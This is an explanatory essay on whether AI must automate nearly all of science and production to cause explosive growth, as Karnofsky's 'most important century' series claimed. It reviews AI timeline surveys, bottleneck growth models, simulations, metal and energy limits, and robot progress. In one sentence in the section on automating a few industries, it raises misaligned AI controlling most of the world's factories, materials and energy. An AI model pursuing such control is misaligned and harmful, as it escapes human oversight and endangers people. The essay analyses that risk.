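# Must AI automate all of science? Karnofsky's critique of his own "most important century" argument

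## What Karnofsky claimed and what he conceded

The "most important century" hypothesis is that the 21st century could be the most important in human history, because people may build AI this century that dramatically speeds up scientific and technological progress. Holden Karnofsky argued for it in 2021 in a series on his blog, Cold Takes. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation whose staff had written many of the technical reports behind the series. He now works at Anthropic, a leading AI company. He wrote in his introduction to *The "most important century" blog post series* that such AI could bring "a deeply unfamiliar future" sooner than most people imagine.

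Karnofsky's argument holds that progress is limited because new ideas come from human minds, whose number grows slowly. If machines could do the same work and help to make more such machines, research would no longer have to wait for people. That condition is demanding, because research involves dealing with broken equipment, getting permits and waiting months for mice to age, as well as thinking. On 28 October 2021, after receiving some reactions and criticisms, Karnofsky published a short post, *Weak point in “most important century”*, naming the need for nearly complete automation as the weakest point of the series.

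### PASTA and the 2021 forecast

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future, as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he describes one kind of AI that he thinks would qualify, which he calls the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. This is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He chose this concept partly to avoid arguments about "artificial general intelligence", since a PASTA system could be narrower than a human mind and still be transformative.

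PASTA could be one system or many, and Karnofsky did not particularly expect a single deliberate project to produce it. He pictured developers training some AIs to write papers, others to design manufacturing processes, others to judge the results, and "manager" AIs to assign the work, until together they could do everything in science and technology that used to require a human. He defined PASTA by the range of work AI could do, without specifying how large the speed-up would have to be.

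Karnofsky argues that more minds mean faster progress because of a feedback loop, a process whose output makes more of its own inputs. People have ideas, some of those ideas make it possible to support more people, and the extra people have more ideas. PASTA systems could run the same loop much faster. They could copy themselves, including temporarily, and run the copies at different speeds, and some of their ideas would be about how to build more and better PASTA systems. Karnofsky thinks they would not need to be superhuman for this, only as good as people at making more PASTA systems.

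He also explains why the computers and AI of 2021 had not started such a loop. They contributed to innovation, but they could not do everything needed to have new ideas and copy themselves more efficiently, so humans still set the pace. The original argument therefore already required AI to do all of these things. On his account, a machine that does most of the work of research is still a tool in a process that moves at human speed.

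As for dates, Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, put the chance of something PASTA-like enough to count as transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These are his own judgements, drawn from several kinds of evidence that do not agree very closely. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, lists them:

- A method called "biological anchors" estimates when it will become affordable to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks that humans do. It gave a 50% chance by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.
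- A much more cautious method looks only at how long people have been trying to build such AI, how much they have invested, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. It gave 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.
- A survey of AI researchers gave about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, which is very nearly Karnofsky's own forecast.

In a footnote to the list, he adds that all these figures refer to something at least as capable as PASTA, so if anything they understate how likely PASTA is. He was less sure of that two months later.

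### The post of October 2021

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky still thinks that if AI could literally automate everything needed for scientific and technological advancement, the dramatic acceleration described in his series would follow. But he asks what happens if AI can automate only 99% of it. AI systems might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or to propose and run them but not get regulatory clearance. The remaining 1% could then plausibly become a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become, and growth could be dramatically lower than the series implies. He does not estimate how much lower.

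His two examples are different kinds of obstacle. An AI that cannot run experiments lacks an ability that better robots might supply. An AI that cannot get clearance may already have every ability it needs, because regulators are people working under a law and may take as long over an excellent application as over a mediocre one. So the 1% includes both problems that engineers might eventually fix and steps that need other people's agreement, and progress in AI bears much more directly on the engineering problems.

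Karnofsky also reconsiders the survey of researchers, which had looked like independent support for his dates. The respondents were forecasting the arrival of machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Machines that literally fit this description would be enough for a productivity explosion, but he concedes that the respondents may have had something slightly weaker in mind. Or they may have pictured machines that match people intellectually but still cannot do certain key jobs in practice, for instance because people do not instinctively trust them. In either case, they would have been forecasting something almost as capable as PASTA but with far less impact.

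Karnofsky's last worry is that even AI that could do everything human researchers do might have to wait for the results of real-world experiments. A trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years, whether humans or AI run it. AI might choose its trials better or run many at once, and simulation might replace some of them. Karnofsky mentions virtual experiments, and faster learning from real ones, only in passing, as something AI would need in neuroscience before it could create "digital people" (people simulated on a computer).

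He calls all of this "about right as stated". He concedes that his conclusions require extreme levels of automation. Humans could keep a few tasks, but only "quite a small and limited set" if they are to avoid slowing things down a lot. He also concedes that he has not spelled out how anyone could reach such levels, which would mean explaining how each activity that progress depends on, including running experiments and waiting for them to finish, could become quick or automatic. He says he has conveyed an intuition for why AI could cause explosive acceleration, but has not demonstrated it thoroughly or in a way that would convince a reader with strong initial doubts. He adds that he has not examined the question as hard as he could, and that he hopes and expects someone else will.

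Karnofsky did not change his mind. The post contains no new probabilities, and he expects further probing to support the picture in the series. He gives two reasons. The first, which can be tested, is that the extreme automation need not reach the whole economy, since a fairly small group of activities (he suggests making computers, solar panels, robots and space probes) might reinforce one another and be enough. The second is that he is relying partly on a way of reasoning he had used before to guess at key conclusions before doing the research. He has many conversations and judges how well informed the various parties are and how much sense they are making. He acknowledges that this is less satisfying and less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI can automate.

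That second reason deserves some weight, because people who fund research have to judge whom to believe on subjects they have not mastered, and Karnofsky had been doing that for years. But his own history with the hypothesis suggests some caution. He recounts that when he and his colleagues first took the idea to AI researchers and economists, they could not state it concretely enough to give anyone a fair chance of refuting it, so they wrote the technical reports and paid outside experts to review them. On bottlenecks, he was still at the earlier stage in October 2021, with plenty of conversations but no detailed case for a critic to attack. He also agreed with sceptics that the discussion of these topics was "too small, homogeneous and insular", which makes it harder to find out who is well informed.

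### What the surveyed researchers may have meant

The point about the survey is the only part of the post that can be checked against existing numbers. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her co-authors published the survey in 2017, with answers from 352 AI researchers. When asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a median date of about 2061. The team put slightly different questions to other respondents, picked at random, and strangely, their dates were much later. The median was about 2104 for when machines could take over AI research and about 2138 for when all occupations would be fully automatable.

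Taken at face value, these dates cannot all be right. A machine that can do every task human workers do can also do AI research, so the second date should be no later than the first. In August 2021 Karnofsky concluded from this that the researchers "weren't thinking very hard about the questions". He called the survey consistent with his own probabilities, though potentially not very informative.

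Karnofsky's October post does not return to these dates, but it allows another reading of them. Suppose that someone who hears "every task" pictures a machine that does the great bulk of what people do, and answers 2061, while someone who has to think about one particular job with all its awkward parts answers 2104. The 43-year gap would then roughly measure how much longer researchers expect it to take to automate the awkward parts. This reading weakens Karnofsky's argument more than he spelled out. If 2061 is the date for "almost everything", then the dates for everything fall after 2100, outside the century the series is about, and the survey no longer supports a forecast of a two-thirds chance by 2100. The reading also contradicts his earlier footnote, because the survey figure would refer to something less capable than PASTA.

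The gap appeared again in two later rounds of the survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). The second, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. The dates below are the years by which the pooled answers gave a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
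| 2016 (published 2017) | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

(The 2136 here is the later paper's figure for the same survey. Karnofsky's source had 2138.)

Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Some of their results favour Karnofsky's first reading, that the answers are not very considered. Half of the respondents were asked for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. These are two ways of asking the same thing, yet the first group gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. If the form of the question can double the answer, that is a reason to be cautious about reading much into a difference between two questions. The date for all occupations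 also moved a lot between editions of the survey, 28 years later in one and 48 years earlier in the next.

Other details suit the October reading better. Before they gave a date for all occupations, respondents had to forecast four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. This put the jobs hardest to automate fresh in their minds, and respondents asked about "every task" had no such prompt. The median respondent also gave only a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after machines could do every task, and an 80% chance that it would be after thirty years. They may have been thinking of bottlenecks or of less capable machines, and either would fit Karnofsky's worry.

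His specific suggestion about trust is weaker. Both questions told respondents to ignore aspects of work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Respondents who followed these instructions would have ignored trust. The same wording counts against an explanation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which attributes the later date for all occupations to the extra time that economic deployment takes. Respondents may well have been thinking about deployment despite the instructions.

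On balance, the survey is weak evidence for either side. It does not show that researchers expect a long wait between AI being able to do nearly every task and being able to do every task. But the series was also wrong to use the survey's date for "every task" as a date for the full automation of science.

The survey is also old. AI Impacts, in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, mentions a 2024 edition whose results were still forthcoming in late October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a standing panel of experts more recently, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. For comparison with Karnofsky's 99%, the definition requires AI that outperforms a very good professional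 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The other 10% could still be left to people, as could all physical work, including most laboratory work. The forecast is explicitly about "almost everything", so it does not imply a date for PASTA.

All of these dates may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though by less than superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) or the general public. Faster progress brings "almost everything" closer, but how long the remainder then takes is a separate question.

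### Losing jobs and automating science

Karnofsky thinks AI could automate science before it automates every job, which is another reason not to read the late dates for all occupations as dates for PASTA. He makes the case in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, a post aimed at people who treat mass unemployment as the near-term problem and explosive progress as a distant one.

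Karnofsky begins with truck drivers. If AI made them all redundant, more than 3 million Americans would lose their jobs, but he expects that they would find others, as displaced workers have through centuries of automation. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task that anyone will pay for, including caring for people who want a human connection, fiddly manual work, interviewing neighbours to collect data, and even producing training data for AI itself. Such jobs might pay rather well, since automation elsewhere would have made the economy richer. Lasting unemployment, even among the least skilled, therefore requires extremely versatile AI. PASTA might not have to match people at certain kinds of motor control and social interaction, and Karnofsky sees a solid chance that it arrives first. On this view, a productivity explosion could begin while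 nearly everybody still had some skill with economic value, so low unemployment would not be a sign that PASTA was far off.

The argument is a fair objection to the assumption that machines must master easy jobs before hard ones, but it is hard to reconcile with the October post. He says PASTA might partly do without motor control and social interaction. Yet he fears that running experiments, obtaining clearance and winning people's trust could delay it, and those require physical work and dealing with people. He can reply that he wrote "certain kinds", and that a machine can handle laboratory samples without being able to comfort a patient. That is probably true of much laboratory work, but it is harder to believe of a clinical trial, where somebody has to persuade patients to enrol and a regulator to agree.

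## How a small remainder of human work can limit progress

Economists studied how slow steps limit growth long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1967 William Baumol observed that the parts of an economy where productivity rises slowly tend to take up a growing share of it. Machines made food cheap, for example, but people did not want to eat much more of it, so they spent the savings elsewhere, often on services that machines had not made cheap. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. As the slow parts' share increases, the growth of the whole economy slows towards their pace.

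In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied Baumol's observation to AI. They treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, and they argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Their most important step for Karnofsky's question is to treat research the same way, as a set of tasks, some of which machines already do. In their own work, these include ordering supplies, analysing data and solving maths problems. If the remaining tasks are essential, they can prevent explosive growth however good machines become at the rest.

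*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) notes, for example, that a computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, because even an enormous increase in the quantity of computing did not make up for the fall in its price.

### The task model

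The model behind the argument treats output as a kind of average over many tasks. With N equally important tasks, and Yᵢ standing for the amount of task i that gets done, output is

Y = [ (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Either people or machines can do a task, and automating it means that machines take it over. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited amounts of a single task make output unlimited, so there are no bottlenecks. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite as long as the amount of even one task is finite. As σ nears 0, output approaches the amount of the scarcest task, much as the number of bicycles a factory can finish depends on whichever part it has fewest of.

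Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. The estimates in those studies run from about 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti regard them as an upper limit for σ. The studies cover ordinary production, so the right number for research could be quite different.

### Working out the 99% case

Suppose research consists of 100 equally important tasks and people do one unit of each, so output is 1. Machines then take over 99 of the tasks and, in the best case, do unlimited amounts of them.

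The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5. The formula then divides one by the amount of each task, averages the results, and divides one by that average. The 99 automated tasks add nothing to the sum, because one divided by an unlimited amount is zero. The last task adds 1, so the average is 1/100 and output is 100. If everyone who used to do the other 99 tasks moves to the last one, people do 100 units of it, the average falls to 1/10,000, and output rises to 10,000.

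For any automated share β, output rises by a factor of (1−β)^(σ/(σ−1)) if the workers stay where they are and (1−β)^(1/(σ−1)) if they all move to the remaining tasks. At β = 0.99 the factors are:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Workers cannot move | Workers all move |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 720 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10,000 |

So automating 99% of research could multiply its output by ten thousand or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on how essential the last task is and whether more people can help with it. Karnofsky's examples differ in how much extra people can help. If AI could analyse data but not run experiments, many displaced analysts could retrain as laboratory technicians. If the last step were a regulator's decision, they could help only if the government hired them as assessors. If the last step were waiting for laboratory mice to age, extra staff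 would not help.

The same distinction affects some well-known low estimates of AI's effect on GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy by cost, GDP would rise by only about 18%. But their calculation assumes that displaced workers produce nothing elsewhere. If half the workforce moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model with the same σ would give a gain of about 48%, which is still far from explosive growth.

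Jones's later figures make the remaining work look more essential. In the published version of his essay on AI and growth, as summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, and replacing it raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives such a small gain from that share only if σ is about 0.2.

### One large gain, or growth that lasts

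These factors measure how much higher output ends up, not how fast it keeps growing. In Aghion and colleagues' model of research, new ideas come from research effort combined with the existing stock of ideas, and on the usual assumption each further advance takes more effort than the last. If the share of research tasks done by machines rises once and then stays fixed, technology ends up at a higher level, but its long-run growth rate does not change. Human researchers are still the scarce input, so growth eventually returns to a pace that depends on how fast their number grows.

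If machines take over a constant fraction of the research tasks that people still do each year, growth is steady and faster than it would otherwise be, but it does not explode. The same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has an effect like that of a growing research workforce. The share of research tasks that machines do approaches 100% without reaching it.

Growth explodes when machines take over the last research task. Research then depends on machines, and the better ideas they produce make the economy richer, so it can build more of them. In the model, income becomes infinite on a definite date. In reality, something the model leaves out would prevent that, but growth would accelerate until it did. Aghion and colleagues find that such an explosion can happen while people still do some of the tasks if σ is exactly 1, but not if σ is below 1. In the very long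 run, then, the gap between automating 99% and 100% of tasks is as large as Karnofsky feared.

But the long run may be far off, and a one-time gain can be very large. American income per person has grown by an average of 2% a year since 1870, a rate at which a sevenfold increase takes about a century. An economy that made the same gain in twenty years would grow by more than 10% a year, and one that made a hundredfold gain in that time would grow by about 26% a year. People living through such growth would hardly care that it was temporary. The speed at which AI automates the first 99% of the work therefore matters at least as much as whether it ever automates the rest.

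### Two simulations

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* starts from Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson assumed that AI would eventually do every task. The paper instead caps this share permanently, on the grounds that law and taste will protect some human work however capable AI becomes. For instance, when the start-up DoNotPay planned to have an AI feed instructions to a lawyer in court, several state bar associations threatened it with criminal charges.

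| Most that AI can ever automate | How long double-digit growth lasts | Peak growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | for ever, from 2037 | 85% a year |
| 99% | 63 years, from 2037 | 81% a year |
| 95% | 47 years, from 2037 | 71% a year |
| 90% | 34 years, from 2038 | 60% a year |
| 80% | 14 years, from 2038 | 44% a year |
| 60% | 10 years, from 2038 | 23% a year |
| 40% | 5 years, from 2044 | 12% a year |
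| 20% | it never starts | 6% a year |

Human tasks eventually hold back growth, as the bottleneck argument implies. But an automation ceiling of 99% barely changes peak growth, and the slowdown comes about sixty years after the boom starts. Even with a ceiling of 60%, the world economy would grow for a decade at rates that no country has sustained for long except while catching up with richer countries.

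In a second version, AI can eventually do every task, but some are much harder to automate. If a tenth of tasks need a million times more computing power than the rest, growth peaks at 59% a year, and AI finishes automating the economy nine years after double-digit growth begins. In some runs of this version, growth peaks before AI has automated the last tasks.

Jones and Tonetti reach very different numbers from those in the table above. They first estimate how much automation has contributed to American growth since 1950, then use a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation to project future output. In the January 2026 version, they found that output would be 4% higher in 2040 than if growth did not accelerate, and 19% higher in 2060. They lowered the 2060 figure to 13% in their March version, and Jones put it at 15% in slides he presented in May, *A.I.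 and Our Economic Future* (2026). These revisions are small compared with the gap between any of these figures and those in the table.

They also tried three scenarios: machines eventually do every task in the economy, people keep 3% of the tasks forever, or the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The three paths are nearly the same for 75 years.

In both simulations, the last few per cent of tasks hardly matter for decades. This is because growth explodes well before AI reaches the ceiling in the capped model, while the economy in Jones and Tonetti's model takes most of a century to get close to full automation.

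### Why the results differ

Both models contain bottlenecks, so they differ mostly in how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950 machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate it takes around forty years to halve what is left, although in their model the rate gradually rises. In Davidson's model AI automates most of the economy's tasks within a couple of decades, because the computing power used for AI grows so fast.

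Jones and Tonetti's second scenario keeps σ at 0.3 but assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they gain on human workers by 9.5 percentage points a year instead of 3.6. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's slides from May, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The second scenario is much closer to the capped simulation than to Jones and Tonetti's headline result. They describe their two scenarios as extremes and say the truth probably lies between them.

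The two simulations also count tasks from different starting points. Jones and Tonetti start with the tasks that people or machines did in 1950, and estimate that machines now do 81% of them, up from about a third. The capped simulation counts only the tasks that AI takes over from today. Reaching its 80% ceiling, which produces growth of 44% a year, is therefore a far bigger change than the 80% automation that the American economy has already reached while growing at its usual pace. Going from 81% to 99% on Jones and Tonetti's count would mean automating about 95% of the work that people still do. A forecast that AI will automate 99% of research is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which tasks are counted and from what date.

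Nobody keeps statistics on the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti based the 1.7% on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They asked it to list a hundred or more essential tasks for each industry and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. The January version of their paper opens with a warning that these estimates are the weakest part of the results and that the numbers are likely to change.

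The sensitivity is considerable. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and that difference drives their account of past growth. A modest error in the other direction would change their forecast for the distant future. In their model, growth can explode while people keep a dwindling share of the tasks if a number they call Φ is above 1:

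Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / current growth

With human improvement at 0.5% a year, automation at 1.7% and total growth at 3%, Φ is almost exactly 1. The January version had it above 1, and the March version has 0.95. An automation rate of 2% would give about 1.1. The available evidence therefore puts Φ too close to 1 to determine whether growth in the model would eventually explode if past trends continued. The prediction that little happens before 2060 is more robust, since it held with Φ both above and below 1, but it still assumes that AI automates work at roughly the historical pace.

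### Objections to the slow forecast

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) responds to the January version and objects that little about the model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas raises productivity in every task at once. In practice, Coey argues, the rewards for removing a bottleneck would be enormous, so firms and researchers would focus on the tasks that hold everything else back. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, which leaves no room for AI that improves AI, and its economy cannot build digital workers to relieve the shortage of human ones.

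The point about incentives works well for technical bottlenecks. If experiments were all that held science back, laboratories would spend heavily on robots to run them. It is weaker for a legal requirement that a human sign something off, because the law would have to change. Wages have also long given employers a reason to automate care work and teaching, yet progress has been slow. Coey would presumably reply that those employers never had a tool as general as AI. That may well be right, but Coey does not build an alternative model to show how much difference it would make, and concedes that suggesting extensions is vastly easier than building them.

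Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) goes further. It predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Some weak links would remain, such as the supply of energy, but most would no longer be human. The elasticity between human and machine tasks would then matter little, since machines could do both. According to the blog, Jones's model would produce much the same explosion given the blog's assumptions, so the disagreement is mainly about when robots will be able to do jobs such as rewiring an old building or looking after a confused patient through the night.

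Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, but he argues that this can't happen until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. His view is closer to Karnofsky's concession than to a denial that AI will matter.

### Fast progress and modest GDP

So far the argument has used economic output as a stand-in for progress, which calls for some care. GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of each good's production, weighted by how much people spend on each good. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, Trammell (2025) constructs an example in which this average stays low even though machines produce everything.

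In a hypothetical economy with one good, output grows by 2% a year. Then a breakthrough automates all production and makes a second good possible. For fourteen years, productivity in both grows by 30% a year, and people put all the extra capacity into the second good because they are growing tired of the first. By the end, the first good accounts for only 1/67 of spending. Productivity in the first good then begins doubling every year, while productivity in the second stays constant. People consume twice as much of the first good each year, but because it is such a small share of spending, GDP grows by only 100%/67, or about 1.5%. Without the second good, measured growth would have been 100%, even though the second good makes everyone better off.

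Trammell distinguishes this from Baumol's cost disease, which concerns goods that already exist, because here a new good slows growth. Jess Riedel, replying to the post, thinks it is still basically Baumol. Riedel gets the same slowdown with both goods available from the start and no automation, because people lose interest in more of the first good. On that view, slow growth after full automation of the economy would imply something rather odd about what people want, since anyone with very large ambitions, such as exploring another galaxy, would keep finding uses for more output.

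Whichever description is better, Trammell's example matters for testing Karnofsky's claim. The claim is about the speed of science and technology, so GDP growth of 1.5% would not refute it, and someone who forecasts modest GDP growth is not necessarily forecasting modest scientific progress. But the example does little to make slow growth likely. Even in Trammell's imaginary economy, GDP first grows by 30% a year for fourteen years, though he says further new goods could be added so that growth never takes off. He does not consider the argument a very strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above the 10% or so a year that several East Asian economies reached while catching up.

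## Whether automating a few activities would be enough

Karnofsky's main reply to his own objection is that full automation need not cover the whole economy. He gives it only a few sentences, but it contains four premises:

1. Explosive change requires full automation in only a small set of activities. His examples are making computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes.
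2. AI and robots could do every step in these activities, including the steps that supply their parts and materials.
3. The activities feed one another. Panels power computers, computers control robots, robots dig up metal and build more of everything on the list, and probes extend the process into space, where energy and metal are abundant.
4. The resulting growth in energy, materials and computing power would transform the world even if people still did all other work.

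Karnofsky leaves the second premise unstated, though the reply fails without it. For the fourth premise, he names two outcomes. One is misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) with access to dangerous amounts of materials and energy. This outcome doesn't depend on medicine, law or any other field where people might slow things down, since an AI that controls most of the world's factories is dangerous even if it can't get a drug approved. The other outcome is digital people, which would also require the faster neuroscience he mentions or some other insight into how to create "digital descendants". That research is outside the set, and some of it probably involves living brains.

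The reply also shifts the argument from research to production. PASTA automates science, but most of the work in building a billion solar panels is mining, smelting and assembly. Growth theory gives this version more support. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not. But the series set out to forecast rapid scientific progress, which is different from a rapid increase in the number of panels.

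### What goes into a solar panel

A solar panel is one of the simpler things on Karnofsky's list. It is mostly glass, with an aluminium frame, silicon cells, silver contacts and copper wiring. Companies have to mine the quartz and ores, refine them, make the cells, assemble the panels, and then ship and install them. Machines already do much of the work inside the cell factory, but people still repair the equipment and do nearly all the installation, often on uneven ground or roofs. Better robots would not shorten the permitting process, which matters most for the mine and the solar farm. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu about AI and explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy points out that new infrastructure typically needs planning permission and an environmental impact assessment.

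Clancy's opponent, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, proposes that a rare input can seriously limit growth only if the economy needs it, nothing can replace it, and no effort could raise its supply by, say, ten times. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has since worked through the main metals in a project that Karnofsky initiated. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the first post in Binder's series, nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about as much copper as has been mined so far. The average ore was about 2% copper in 1900 and is about 0.5% today. Once the economy had grown tenfold, mines would be working ore of about 0.15% and would need more than three times as much equipment per tonne of metal as today. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside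 ordinary minerals, and extracting them takes at least a hundred times as much energy.

Copper still fails Besiroglu's test, because aluminium is practically inexhaustible and can replace it in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable has to be thicker, but it weighs half as much. It is less clear whether silver fails too. One commenter on Binder's post calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces, though panel makers would presumably switch to copper contacts long before costs got that high.

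Computer chips are harder to dismiss as a bottleneck, and the robots in a panel factory need them. Other commenters doubted that any amount of money could double the output of advanced chips every year, because the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light are complex and have long lead times. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to hold it back, but conceded that data on a broader industry might hide the problem. The commenters have the stronger argument, because in a model that measures inputs in dollars, a machine with few suppliers and a long waiting list is a minor expense even if nothing can replace it. Such a machine is the sort of 1% that worried Karnofsky.

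The set is therefore much larger than four products. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes a fast-growing economy that consists mainly of machinery, metals, energy and construction. That economy can do without automated doctors, lawyers or babysitters, but it needs machines for most kinds of heavy physical work.

### What robots could do in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model so far for controlling robots. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and arranged them in the order the line needed, with a 96% success rate. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that DeepMind has not disclosed the number of attempts or the length of the trial. Even if the figure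 is accurate, 96% is low for industry. A robot that had to get twenty such steps right in a row, with no chance to correct a mistake, would succeed only 44% of the time.

Results on other tasks vary widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded 93% of the time at closing a toolbox lid, 75% at taking down a hanging cup and 52% at brushing rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier model never succeeded at the lid or dustpan tasks.

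General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of models controlling a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practices a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it has written. The robotics company XDOF had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra operate real two-armed robots on 16 tasks, 30 times each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Its predecessor had managed 19.6% two months earlier. Earlier models had failed all 143 attempts at one of the tasks, spreading out a T-shirt.

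Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. This supports Binder's view that poor control has limited robots more than poor bodies have. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines capable of skilled work have existed for decades. If Binder is right, robots should improve roughly as fast as AI in general. But Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and none of these tests comes close to installing and wiring a solar farm unaided. Karnofsky's second premise is not yet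 true, though it looks much closer to being true than it did in 2021.

### How fast robots could build robots

*The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) found no research that put a time frame on fully automating computer production. Binder doesn't give a date either, but estimates how fast the loop would run once it started. Binder starts with US government tables of what about 400 industries buy from one another, adds robots at $30,000 each and the computers to run them, and calculates how fast the whole stock of machines and buildings could reproduce itself without workers.

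With allowances for poorer ores, a renewable electricity grid and construction delays, output doubles every 1.2 years, or every nine months if factories never stop. If the owners consume part of the output instead of reinvesting it, the 1.2-year doubling time might rise to 2.2 years. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* also allows production methods to change, which lowers the central estimate of the doubling time to between four and eight months.

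Binder considers the one-year figure consistent with a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an Oxford research institute. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots unaided, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. The first phase needs no capable robots, so an industrial boom could begin while people still did the physical work, although the number of workers would limit how far it went.

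*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* explains that energy is the slowest part of the loop. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again, whereas machinery and metals double in months in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Building a capital stock four times today's would use up most of the world's oil. An economy that ran on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would still grow extremely fast, doubling in closer to two years than one.

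Binder also allows for tasks that machines never learn. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it, as in the task model when σ is close to 0 and all workers can move to the remaining tasks. That is a little over four doublings, by which time Binder expects engineers to have automated the rest. Extra workers would not help if the last task were issuing a permit. Binder argues that the build-out would then move to whichever state or country allowed it, and the others would fall behind. That is plausible for factories, but copper deposits cannot move, and a permissive country would need either the whole supply chain or trading partners willing to fill the gaps.

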